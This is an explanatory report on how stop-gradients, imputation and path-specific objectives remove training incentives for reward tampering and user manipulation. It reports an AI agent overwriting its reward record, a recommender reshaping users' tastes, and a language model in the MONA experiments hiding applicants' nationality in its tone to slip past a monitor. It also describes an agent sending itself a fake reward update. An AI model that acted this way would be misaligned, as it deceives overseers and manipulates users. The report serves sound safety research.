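# Stop-gradients as a way to remove incentives for reward tampering and manipulation

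## How a learning rule can ignore part of an action's effect

In machine learning, a stop-gradient is an operation that passes a value on unchanged but treats it as a constant when a program takes derivatives. It is routine in neural-network code, and AI safety researchers also use the idea to remove incentives for unwanted behavior. A system that learns from reward tends to do more of whatever earned the reward, even when that is unwelcome. For example, an agent can corrupt the record that holds its score. This is reward tampering, which means influencing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) asks whether sufficiently capable agents will always find ways to shortcut their reward signal. A recommender system can also change its users' tastes until they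 are easier to please. If the learning rule treats effects like these as constants, it never credits the agent for producing them, so training gives the agent no reason to learn to produce them.

Some researchers consider stop-gradients a good safety tool. Others argue that the removed incentive can return in a way the designer overlooked, or that an agent trained this way does badly against anyone who can predict it. Much of the disagreement comes from a few lines of calculus about which parts of an action's effect a learning rule counts.

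### Policies, rewards and gradients

In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability. The agent samples an action from those probabilities, the environment responds, and the agent receives a number called the reward. When the policy is a neural network, the probabilities depend on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers written as θ. Training searches for values of θ that make the average reward high.

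Training usually searches for better parameters by gradient ascent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope measures how fast the average reward rises as that parameter increases. The training program estimates the gradient, takes a small step in its direction, and repeats. Because the program uses only the slopes to update the parameters, even an effect that greatly increases reward has no influence on what the agent learns if the slope calculation leaves it out.

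### The stop-gradient operation

The documentation of JAX, a widely used numerical library, describes its version of the operation as the identity function with the flow of gradients cut off. It gives an example that fits on two lines, where sg stands for stop-gradient:

derivative of x² at x = 3: 6
derivative of sg(x)² at x = 3: 0

Both expressions equal 9, but in the second, the program treats the 9 as a fixed number that doesn't depend on x.

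A programmer can also apply a stop-gradient to only part of an expression. At x = 3, the product x · sg(x) has the value 9 and the derivative 3, because differentiation treats sg(x) as a constant. Suppose x is how sensational a headline is, and the reward is the headline's direct appeal times the reader's agitation, both of which equal x. At x = 3, the full derivative is 6, with 3 coming from appeal and 3 from agitation. A stop-gradient on agitation removes its contribution, so the learning rule ignores the effect of x on agitation. The remaining derivative of 3 still moves x upward, and the reader still grows more agitated.

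No ordinary function behaves like this, because a function equal to x everywhere has slope 1 everywhere. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson therefore call the operator a notational convention that refers to what the software does, though they note that it can still be used in valid derivations.

### The two terms of the gradient

Let the reward depend on the action a and, possibly, on the parameters directly. The average reward is then

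J(θ) = E[R(a, θ)], with a sampled from the policy π_θ.

Reward can depend directly on θ because people react to what they know an agent is like, as well as to what it does. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers cannot tell which style it has picked, so they behave the same either way, and the data favour careful driving. Once a whole fleet drives carefully and everyone knows it, other drivers start cutting the cars off. Comparing careful days with aggressive days will not reveal this drawback, because it comes from the policy. The policy affects reward here through a parameter channel, a route by which its parameters affect reward other than through the sampled action being reinforced.

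The gradient separates the two kinds of effect. Written as a sum over actions, the average reward is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a) R(a, θ).

Both factors contain θ, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇J(θ) = Σ R(a, θ) ∇π_θ(a) + Σ π_θ(a) ∇R(a, θ).

The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the thing divided by the thing, so ∇π_θ(a) equals π_θ(a) ∇log π_θ(a). Substituting this turns both sums into averages over sampled actions:

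∇J(θ) = E[R(a, θ) ∇log π_θ(a)] + E[∇R(a, θ)].

In this report, the action term is the first average and the parameter term is the second. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) states this formula for the general case. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) derives it step by step and notes that people often ignore the parameter term, because the quantity being averaged often depends only on the sample.

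The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, computes the action term. The agent samples an action and observes the reward, and the program shifts θ to make that action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. Averaged over many samples, these shifts approximate E[R ∇log π]. The method needs only the reward's numerical value, so the environment can be a black box and the reward can be discontinuous. The parameter term requires the slope of the reward with respect to θ, which can't be determined from rewards collected at a single setting of θ, so the estimator leaves that term out.

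Textbooks justify the omission by assuming that only the policy depends on its parameters, θ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the environment's dynamics drop out of the gradient because θ does not appear in them. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) likewise treats everything except the policy as constant with respect to θ. Where this assumption is true, the gradient is exact and includes delayed effects. An action that leads to a better situation ten steps later is credited for it, because the benefit comes through the action.

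In code, the omission is a stop-gradient (sg). To obtain the estimator from standard software, the programmer differentiates log π_θ(a) · R̂, where R̂ is a sampled reward that the program treats as a constant. The expected update is the gradient of E[R(a, sg(θ))], so ordinary policy-gradient training already leaves out the effect carried by the parameter channel.

A toy example that Foerster and colleagues built for a different purpose shows the damage this can do. A coin lands heads with probability θ and pays 1 − θ for heads and 1 + θ for tails. The average payment is 1 + θ − 2θ², which peaks at 1.125 when θ is one quarter. The action term is −2θ, so a learner that follows it alone drives θ down to zero, where the average payment is only 1.

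A learning rule can restore the parameter term. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) studies environments that shift in response to the current policy. One example is a bank whose approval rate gradually changes the credit scores of the population it lends to. The paper's gradient adds two terms to the usual action term, one for how the policy changes the environment's transitions and one for how it changes the rewards. In a gridworld test, the corrected method reached an average return of about 18, while a method that repeatedly retrained without accounting for its own influence stayed near 0. However, the correction requires a differentiable model of how the world reacts to the learner's policy, and such models are rarely available.

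### Newcomb's problem, worked through

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first published in 1969, isolates the parameter term better than any coin example. You are offered a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected you to two-box. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Nozick found two seemingly valid ways to reason about this. The first is that people who take both boxes mostly find the opaque one empty, so you should take only the opaque box. The second is that the opaque box's contents are already fixed, and whatever they are, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, so you should take both.

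Now let a learning agent play many rounds. It one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor reads p, perhaps from the agent's source code, and fills the opaque box with probability p. On average,

one-boxing earns 1,000,000p,
two-boxing earns 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Weighting the two by how often the agent does each gives

J(p) = p · 1,000,000p + (1 − p)(1,000,000p + 1,000) = 1,000 + 999,000p.

The full derivative is +999,000. The best policy is to one-box always and collect the million.

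The score-function estimator arrives at the opposite. Raising p moves probability from two-boxing to one-boxing, so the action term is the difference between their average earnings, which is −1,000 whatever p may be. The parameter term is +1,000,000, because a higher p fills the box more often, and this is the part that the estimator drops. An agent that starts at p = 0.9 finds that one-boxing pays $900,000 on average and two-boxing $901,000. It shifts toward two-boxing. At the new, lower p both averages are worse, but the gap between them is still $1,000 in favour of two-boxing, and the agent shifts again. It slides from about $900,000 a round to $1,000 a round, and at every step of the way its comparison of the two actions is correct. (A real network would set p through some other parameter, such as the input to a logistic curve. That changes the speed of the slide and leaves its direction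 alone.)

If the predictor can also foresee the sampled action itself, for example because it has the seed of the agent's random-number generator, then one-boxing always earns $1,000,000 and two-boxing always earns $1,000. The average reward is still 1,000 + 999,000p, but the reward no longer depends on p once the action is given. The parameter term is therefore zero, and the action term is the full +999,000. The same estimator now learns to one-box.

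Bell and colleagues point out that the problem is still an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem if the predictor foresees the action with a fixed accuracy below 100%. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing earns $990,000 on average and two-boxing earns $11,000, a difference a learner would easily detect. They consider the policy-reading predictor more realistic for AI, since a program can randomise its individual choices while its source code reveals the probabilities.

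When a predictor reads p imperfectly, the best policy depends on the predictor's accuracy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) varies this accuracy from 50% (guessing) to 100%. With its payoffs, one-boxing becomes optimal above 55%, and an agent with a model of such predictors chose the better policy at each accuracy. The score-function estimator would favor two-boxing equally at every accuracy, because the predictor's accuracy enters only through the parameter term.

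The same arithmetic appears in language model training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself. Two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn 0, while a lone defector earns 2 and the cooperator it exploits loses 1. If every copy cooperates with probability p, cooperation earns 2p − 1 on average and defection earns 2p, so the action term is −1 at every p. The average reward is p, which has a slope of +1. The slope is 2 higher than the action term because it also includes the benefit of facing a copy that has become more cooperative. The training rule compared each sampled answer with others from the same group, so it strengthened defection whenever a group contained both cooperation and defection.

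### Tampering that an action carries out

Policy gradients are not safe from tampering by default, even though they ignore the policy's influence on the reward through a predictor who reads the policy. The example of the predictor who foresees the action shows why. The score-function estimator picks up everything about the reward that varies with the sampled action, and agents do most tampering through their actions.

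Suppose an agent can either do its task, for a recorded reward of 1, or overwrite the record to read 10. If it overwrites with probability q, the average recorded reward is 1 + 9q. The slope of 9 comes entirely from the action term. Once the agent has overwritten the record a few times by chance, the estimator pushes it to do so more often.

Wrapping the recorded reward in a stop-gradient would not help either, because the estimator already treats that number as a constant and still multiplies by it. To make the learner ignore the effect of overwriting the record, a designer has to change the number. If the program scores the overwriting action by the reward an untouched record would have shown, which is 0 because the task remains undone, the slope changes from +9 to −1 and the agent learns to work. A stop-gradient can help when the designer has a differentiable model of the world and sends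 gradients through it, as in the headline example. The influence on the reader is then a separate part of the derivative, and a stop-gradient in the right place removes it.

Treutlein and Hudson draw this distinction for systems that make forecasts. Differentiating a forecast's score while holding the outcome fixed leaves out the forecast's influence on events. Training the same system with policy gradients would bring that influence back in, because the sampled forecast is then treated like any other action. They mention decoupled approval, which asks for feedback on a separately sampled action, as a way to make policy gradients ignore the influence again. In each case, someone has to decide which effect the learner should ignore and design the training signal to exclude it.

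### Causal influence diagrams and the incentive to control

That decision requires a map of the routes from action to reward. The standard map is a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show direct causal influence. A square marks the agent's decision, a diamond marks the utility (the reward it maximises), and circles mark everything else. A channel is a chain of arrows that ends at the diamond.

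*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has over a variable when influencing that variable is a means to higher reward. Formally, suppose the agent makes its optimal decision, but the variable X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the decision's other effects stay the same. If expected utility changes for every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over X. In symbols, E[U_{X_d}] differs from E[U], given what the agent observes when it decides.

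Applying the definition directly requires numbers that designers rarely have. The graphical test needs only the arrows. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. "Admits" means that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive. The incentive is therefore impossible without such a path, but a path doesn't guarantee that the actual system has the incentive.

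Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The system may therefore gain by stirring up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. In the causal diagram of this new design, opinions no longer lead to the reward. The posts still change the user's opinions, but the paper's definition of an incentive deliberately disregards such side effects. The change also fails if the click model has learned the effect of earlier posts on the user, so they suggest training it on posts offered individually.

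The test's result depends on drawing the arrows correctly and on what the square represents. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who reads p, no arrow leads from the sampled action to the opaque box, so an agent that chooses actions has no incentive to control the box's contents. If the square instead represents the choice of policy, there is a path from the policy to the prediction, then to the box, and then to the money. The score-function estimator ignores the policy's effect along this path.

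### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for decades, mostly between two rules of choice. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that one would be most pleased to learn one had chosen. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put the two side by side as formulas. Leaving out the agent's observations,

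CDT maximises E[U | do(D = d)],
EDT maximises E[U | D = d].

The "do" means that someone sets the decision D from outside, which cuts every arrow leading into it. In the diagram of Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy has arrows toward both the decision and the prediction. CDT cuts the arrow into the decision, which makes the decision independent of the prediction. For any fixed chance that the box is full, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so CDT two-boxes. EDT keeps the arrow, so against a predictor who is right 99% of the time it values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, and it one-boxes.

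Policy gradients can behave like CDT without implementing it, because the estimator compares average rewards across the actions sampled under one policy, whether or not those actions caused the rewards. When the predictor reads only p, the action gives no information about the box beyond what p already gives, so the comparison matches CDT's and training ends at two-boxing. Two-boxing is also the only ratifiable policy in this version, meaning the only one that chooses only actions that are best given that the policy is in place. When the predictor foresees the action from the random seed, the action is correlated with the box being full but still doesn't cause it. CDT would therefore still recommend taking both boxes, but the correlation affects the average rewards, so policy gradients lead to one-boxing, as EDT recommends.

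### Updates that climb no hill

Gradient ascent on J moves the parameters in the direction that increases average reward fastest. A learner with a stop-gradient sometimes does the same for a different function, one that leaves out the ignored effect. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the estimator gives −1,000, which is the slope of the function −1,000p. A function whose gradient matches the update always exists when there is a single parameter and the update is continuous, but may not exist when there are two or more parameters.

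For example, an agent might enter a room with probability x and, once inside, press a button with probability y for a reward of 1. The average reward is xy, so the full gradient is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If the learning rule counts the effect of pressing the button but ignores the effect of entering the room on the later reward, its update is 0 in the x direction and x in the y direction. No function has this update as its gradient, because a function whose slope in the x direction is 0 everywhere depends only on y, so its slope in the y direction cannot change with x. In general, the cross-derivatives of a smooth function must match, meaning that the rate at which the x-slope changes with y must equal the rate at which the y-slope changes with x. Here the first rate is 0 and the second is 1.

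The room is a simplified version of the counterexample that Nota and Thomas (2020) used in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* to criticize a common practice. Many algorithms discount rewards, giving them less weight the later they arrive. The exact gradient of discounted reward contains the discount factor in two places, but most implementations drop one of them. Nota and Thomas prove that the resulting update is not the gradient of any function, because it ignores how changing the parameters alters which states the agent visits. They checked eight well-known algorithms in a popular code library and found the incorrect update in all eight implementations, but only one of the accompanying papers acknowledged the choice.

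When an update rule is not the gradient of any function, small steps are no longer guaranteed to lead to a local peak. Nota and Thomas construct a case where the update settles on the worst available policy, whether reward is discounted or not. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate how good a situation is, does not follow a gradient either, but under known conditions it settles close to the best estimate its model can represent. An agent trained with a deliberate stop-gradient may therefore not be maximising anything, so its designer has to work out from the update rule itself where training will settle.

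## The case for removing an incentive instead of penalising behaviour

When an agent earns reward in an unwelcome way, designers usually penalise what it did, which is sensible for many tasks. *RLVP* (2026) deals with agents that act in the outside world, for example by making phone calls for a customer. Software can easily detect many bad moves, such as a call outside business hours, even when it cannot tell whether the agent is making progress. *RLVP* therefore penalises the bad moves and rewards the final outcome.

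To write a penalty of this sort, a designer has to know which actions are bad. There is no agreed list of the political opinions a news feed should leave its readers with, and readers might object more to a company that wrote one than to a feed that changed their minds by accident. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) argues that in cases like this, designers should make sure the agent gains nothing by influencing readers' opinions, instead of looking for a better reward.

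### Delicate states

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A power station's cooling system is manipulable because it is easy to sabotage, but an engineer can write down the temperature it should keep, so it isn't subtle and therefore isn't delicate.

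They give five reasons why a state can be subtle. There may be no acceptable ranking of its values, as with a user's political views. There may be a ranking that the designers don't trust themselves to describe. A well-specified reward may be impossible to enforce. For example, if the state is the computer memory that holds the reward function, an agent that alters the memory can also delete the penalty for altering it. The law may forbid the reward, since an agent that deliberately moves an asset's price may be manipulating a market. Finally, designers may leave a state out of the reward to keep roles separate, much as a legal system may ask judges to apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

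Leaving the state out of the reward function does not remove the incentive to influence it. For example, a recommender rewarded only for clicks can still get more clicks by changing its users' opinions.

Removing the incentive is safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They also borrow a distinction from computer security between preventing accidents and stopping intruders. Requiring a typed confirmation before deleting files, for example, does only the first. Their method suits states that are likewise protected from accidents but vulnerable to deliberate interference.

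### Indifference and preservation

Having no incentive to change a state is different from having an incentive to preserve it. If a designer penalises a news feed for any change in a reader's opinions, the feed has an incentive to keep those opinions fixed, perhaps by hiding news that would change the reader's mind. A feed that is indifferent to the reader's opinions has no reason to hide or promote news because of its effect on them.

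*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. It measures the shift against the preferences the person would have developed under a baseline policy, so it allows ordinary change. But once the shift reaches the limit, the system can get more reward by steering preferences back toward the baseline, so it again has an incentive to manage them.

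Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe their agent as one that does not intend to affect the delicate state. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of intention precisely. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the payout, because he would not light the fire if he could get the money without it. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway.

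Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical test for this kind of intention is the same as the test for an instrumental control incentive. Cutting the path from the decision through the outcome to the utility therefore removes the intention, but Alice still loses her car.

### Building a path-specific objective

The method relies on a type of hypothetical in which one variable takes the value it would have had under a different decision, while the decision itself stays the same. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects test results both directly and through attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, we can suppose that the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been if the lecture had gone online.

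A path-specific objective uses the same device to exclude a causal path. The designer divides the world's state into a delicate part Z and a robust part S, which covers everything the agent may freely influence. In the causal diagram, the designer then deletes every arrow into Z from the agent's current and later actions and from the robust states that follow them. The designer fills in, or imputes, the values of Z by choosing a default action ā and working out how Z would have developed after it. The agent's later actions come from the policy it currently expects to follow.

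An ordinary agent and a path-specific agent then solve different problems:

ordinary: choose a to maximise E[U(a, Z_a)]
path-specific: choose a to maximise E[U(a, Z_ā)].

Here Z_a is the delicate state that would follow the agent's actual choice, and Z_ā is the one that would follow the default. The altered diagram has no path from a through Z to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over Z.

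A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) supplies an example that is easy to calculate. A site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves the first time she doesn't click. She clicks each cat post with probability 50%. She clicks the first panda post with probability only 40%, but reading it makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks every panda post after it. The expected numbers of clicks are

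five cat posts: 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … ≈ 0.97
five panda posts: 0.4 × 5 = 2
five panda posts, with her original tastes imputed: 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.66.

An ordinary click-maximiser shows pandas, while a path-specific agent compares 0.97 with 0.66 and shows cats. It gives up about half the clicks, as the designer wanted, because the extra clicks came from changing the user.

### Choosing the imputed value

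Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate what the delicate state would have been. They consider a policy baseline the most principled. The designer picks a trustworthy default policy, such as recommending posts at random, and simulates how the state would develop under it, which requires a good simulator. A state baseline needs only a rule for how the state tends to change by itself, for example that users slowly become fonder of what they already like. The simplest choice is a fixed state, which uses a recorded value and assumes that little would have changed. In all three, the estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive returns.

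The fixed state has a drawback that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls reward lock-in. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob would object beforehand but want more once converted. If the system scores each step by Bob's current opinion, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so over a long enough period it converts him. Scoring by his initial opinion prevents this if he starts out unconverted. If he starts out as a believer, however, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. He then stays a believer, even though the system isn't keeping him one as a means to anything.

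A stop-gradient also removes the incentive to influence a state, but it keeps the state's actual value. Imputation can change the value as well, and this can lead to different behaviour. Suppose that x is how sensational a headline is, the reader's agitation is z = x/2, and the reward is x(1 + z) − x², where the last term is a cost to the publisher's reputation. Gradient ascent then gives

every effect counted: slope 1 − x, settling at x = 1
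stop-gradient on z: slope 1 + z − 2x = 1 − 1.5x, settling at x = 2/3
z imputed as 0: slope 1 − 2x, settling at x = 1/2.

The stop-gradient learner gets no credit for agitating the reader. But sensational headlines earn more reward when the reader is agitated, and the learner adapts to the reader's current state. Its new headlines agitate the reader a little more, and it adapts again until it reaches 2/3. The learner with the imputed value writes for a calm reader even when the actual reader is agitated.

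The effect of using a fixed state depends on when the designer records it. If the designer records the reader's agitation once, before the first headline, the learner settles at 1/2. If the designer records it again after every headline, each round starts from the agitation the last round caused, and the learner settles at 2/3 too.

### The barging example

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt test their objective in a small world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person blocks it, and that person's position is the delicate state. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward but clears the short route.

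An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, earning a reward of 10. The paper also scores each agent with an "oracle" reward that subtracts 11 for barging, which gives this agent −1. Training with that penalty would solve the problem here, but the paper leaves it out because the example represents cases where nobody can write the penalty.

The path-specific agent evaluates its options as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. Under that assumption, barging would not clear the short way, so the agent takes the long way. It scores 1 on both the ordinary reward and the oracle's.

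The agent is then given a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, it takes the short way, because the imputed position is now the river. Its average reward rises to 1.43, but its oracle score is 0.9. The gap of 0.53 implies that it barges in about one run in twenty. An agent that stuck to the long way after an accident would incur the same penalty without collecting the 10, so its oracle score would be about 0.5.

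The objective does not penalise barging. If shoving past the person saved a step on the long way round, a path-specific agent would have a reason to do it, because in the imputed world the person is safely back on the path afterwards.

The same indifference rules out welcome influence. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained path-specific agents in two signalling games. In one, a defender is strong 90% of the time, and an attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. Always acting strong earns the defender 2.9 on average, against 2.8 for honesty, so an ordinary agent learns to bluff. When the designers cut the path from the defender's signal to the attacker's decision, the agent learned the honest policy.

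In the other game, the agent sees a number and another player has to guess it. The agent can earn reward only by influencing the guess, so the path-specific agent learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues got honest and useful behaviour in both games by using a shield, a program that checks each candidate policy for deception and rejects those that deceive. The shield worked because the games were small enough for it to test every possible situation. In a larger world, it would face the detection problem that path-specific objectives are meant to avoid.

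### Earlier designs as special cases

Several researchers had already proposed ways to remove particular incentives. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that these proposals differ mainly in what they treat as delicate and what they impute in its place. For example, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks. This is the frozen preference model in the table below.

| Earlier design | Delicate state | What the design imputes |
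|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the effect through a channel | Any variable the designer names | Its value under a separate draw from the agent's own policy |
| Counterfactual reward | The reward function, or the process that learns it | What it would have been under a default policy |
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces feedback | Feedback on a second action sampled from the same policy |
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | The preferences as first learned |
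| Current-reward-function optimization | The future reward function | Today's reward function |
| Context swapping | The population the learner serves | A different population at each step, from a fixed pool |

Context swapping only weakens the incentive, because the learner returns to the same population after a fixed number of steps and can benefit from what it did there earlier. All of these designs also depend on the delicate state being stable, an assumption that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say earlier work had not acknowledged.

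The oldest formula in the table shows how a stop-gradient and imputation are related. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalised an idea of Chris Olah's. Let A be the action, B the variable to ignore and C the outcome. The formula evaluates a new policy d′ while the agent follows policy d by drawing one action from d to determine B, then a separate action from d′ to determine C given that B. A policy is optimal if, when B comes from that policy, no alternative scores higher than it does. In the headline example this condition gives x = 2/3, the same as the stop-gradient, because B takes the value that the agent's own policy produces.

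An agent that follows Taylor's rule can badly misjudge how much reward it will earn. A commenter on the post imagined an agent that picks 0 or 1 and earns 1 if an opponent's number differs from its own. The opponent sees the agent's number and copies it, so the agent always earns 0. Under Taylor's rule, the best policy is to pick at random, and that policy has an expected reward of 0.5.

The rule also makes the agent ignore warning signs. In another commenter's example, a coin toss decides whether someone will press a button. The agent sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip, which is worth something only if the person presses the button, or a staple, which is worth something only if they don't. If the paperclip is worth 3 and the staple 2, an agent that used the coin would average 2.5. Taylor's agent imputes a button press that is independent of the coin, so it always makes paperclips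 and averages 1.5. The path-specific agent in the barging example did respond to a delicate state that had already changed, but an agent that is indifferent to the channel disregards evidence, such as the coin, about a change still to come.

### Removing incentives from language-model agents

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to language models. They use "patching" to mean the usual practice of noticing bad behaviour and then changing the reward, and argue that it will fail once agents find strategies that overseers cannot recognise as bad. Their method trains the agent only on the reward for its current step. To make the agent plan ahead, an overseer adds approval for steps that look useful for the future, without seeing what they lead to.

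In effect, MONA treats everything after the current step as delicate and replaces it with the overseer's forecast. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that the agent has a control incentive over its current state, reward and approval, but not over later states and rewards. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

One experiment in the MONA paper compares MONA with a penalty. A language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and then accept or reject the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model avoided the penalty but still conveyed the nationality by describing the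 same finances in a warmer or colder tone. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

The experiment is good evidence that a penalty can fail where removing the incentive works, but it doesn't show that the penalty taught the model to hide information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid it. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

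The benefit depends on where the approval comes from. When the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the result as approval, the agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. Basing approval on results had restored the incentive that MONA removes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines this problem and notes that the method approaches ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on outcomes.

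One drawback of MONA is that an agent trained with it will not learn strategies that are excellent but incomprehensible to its overseer, such as move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose reward hacks they expected people to detect and patch.

### Effects that experiments cannot measure

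A designer who wants to use a path-specific objective has to estimate it, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt concede that experiments cannot in general identify path-specific effects over more than one time step. The problem arises when a variable affects reward both through a path that should count and through one that should not. Suppose a recommender's posts keep a user on the site for an hour. The advertising revenue from that hour should count, but the hour also shapes the user's opinions, and the effect of those opinions on later revenue should not. The objective requires the revenue from a user who spent the hour on the site but has the opinions of someone who didn't. An experiment can show different posts to different users, but it can't observe this combination, because each user either spends the hour or doesn't. The method works best in simulation because a simulator can run the same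 user twice and carry the opinions from one run into the other.

Armstrong and Gorman show how this can make the method fail even when the designer has plenty of data. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and earns money when they buy weapons. A longsword and a mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. A player who loses to a mace overrates maces, and the designer wants the algorithm to ignore this, so it imputes the player's original ranking of the weapons. But the player also learns how to use a mace by losing to one.

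The algorithm now has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned to use a mace but still ranked the two weapons equally. No such player appears in the example's data, and two models fit that data equally well. If the algorithm learns that purchases depend on the ranking, it predicts a longsword and the incentive disappears. If it learns that purchases depend on the player's knowledge, it predicts a mace and keeps matching new players with mace-wielders. The designer could also impute the player's original knowledge, but a commenter on the post points out that each additional variable imputed makes the algorithm worse at its job.

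*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) examines whether giving a language model a persona changes only the answers that the persona should affect. It describes the problem in terms of path-specific effects but does not claim to identify them, because the relevant variables are hidden inside the model and the assumptions needed to identify the effects are untestable. Instead, it uses questions where the persona should have no effect, so any change in the answers must have come by a forbidden route and can be measured with an ordinary experiment. A designer can use this method to audit a finished system, but it provides no training objective for cases where legitimate and forbidden routes mix.

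### When the delicate state is not stable

An agent with a perfectly estimated objective can still change the delicate state by accident. In the panda example, if every post on the site changed the user's opinions, her opinions would change whichever posts the site chose. A single example can prove a state unstable, but Farquhar, Carey and Everitt know of no general way to prove a state stable. They call stability an empirical question and a matter of degree. They think it is a reasonable assumption for systems that engineers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for states that already withstand pressure from many sides, such as political preferences.

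The assumption about political preferences is much weaker than the one about code. As they acknowledge, the posts that a user finds most interesting may also be the ones that radicalise her. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone would then still do so by recommending interesting posts, and in their recommender simulation even random recommendations shifted users' preferences. When Armstrong and Gorman raised a similar objection, someone replying on behalf of the researchers who had defined control incentives agreed that an agent could still influence a variable as a side effect, and said they had added the word "instrumental" to the term to make this clear. The response to this was that "side effect" understates the danger, because an agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the variable.

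For an unstable state, a designer also needs some restriction on behaviour. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) combines the two approaches in one network. During an initial upbringing, a "mother" teaches one part of the network to judge which actions take proper care of someone else. The agent's own reward trains a separate part, which ranks actions by how well they serve the agent. The agent then takes the highest-ranked action that the judging part permits. No gradient from the reward reaches the judging part, so the reward cannot train it to become more lenient. The reward can still train the agent to favour harmful actions that the judging part permits by mistake.

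## Judging plans by the current reward function

A reward function is usually a program on a computer, and a capable agent may find a way to change it. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code with the right sequence of moves. An agent rewarded for its score could use the bug to set its score directly. They also imagine an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and sends itself a fake update with a reward function that gives higher rewards.

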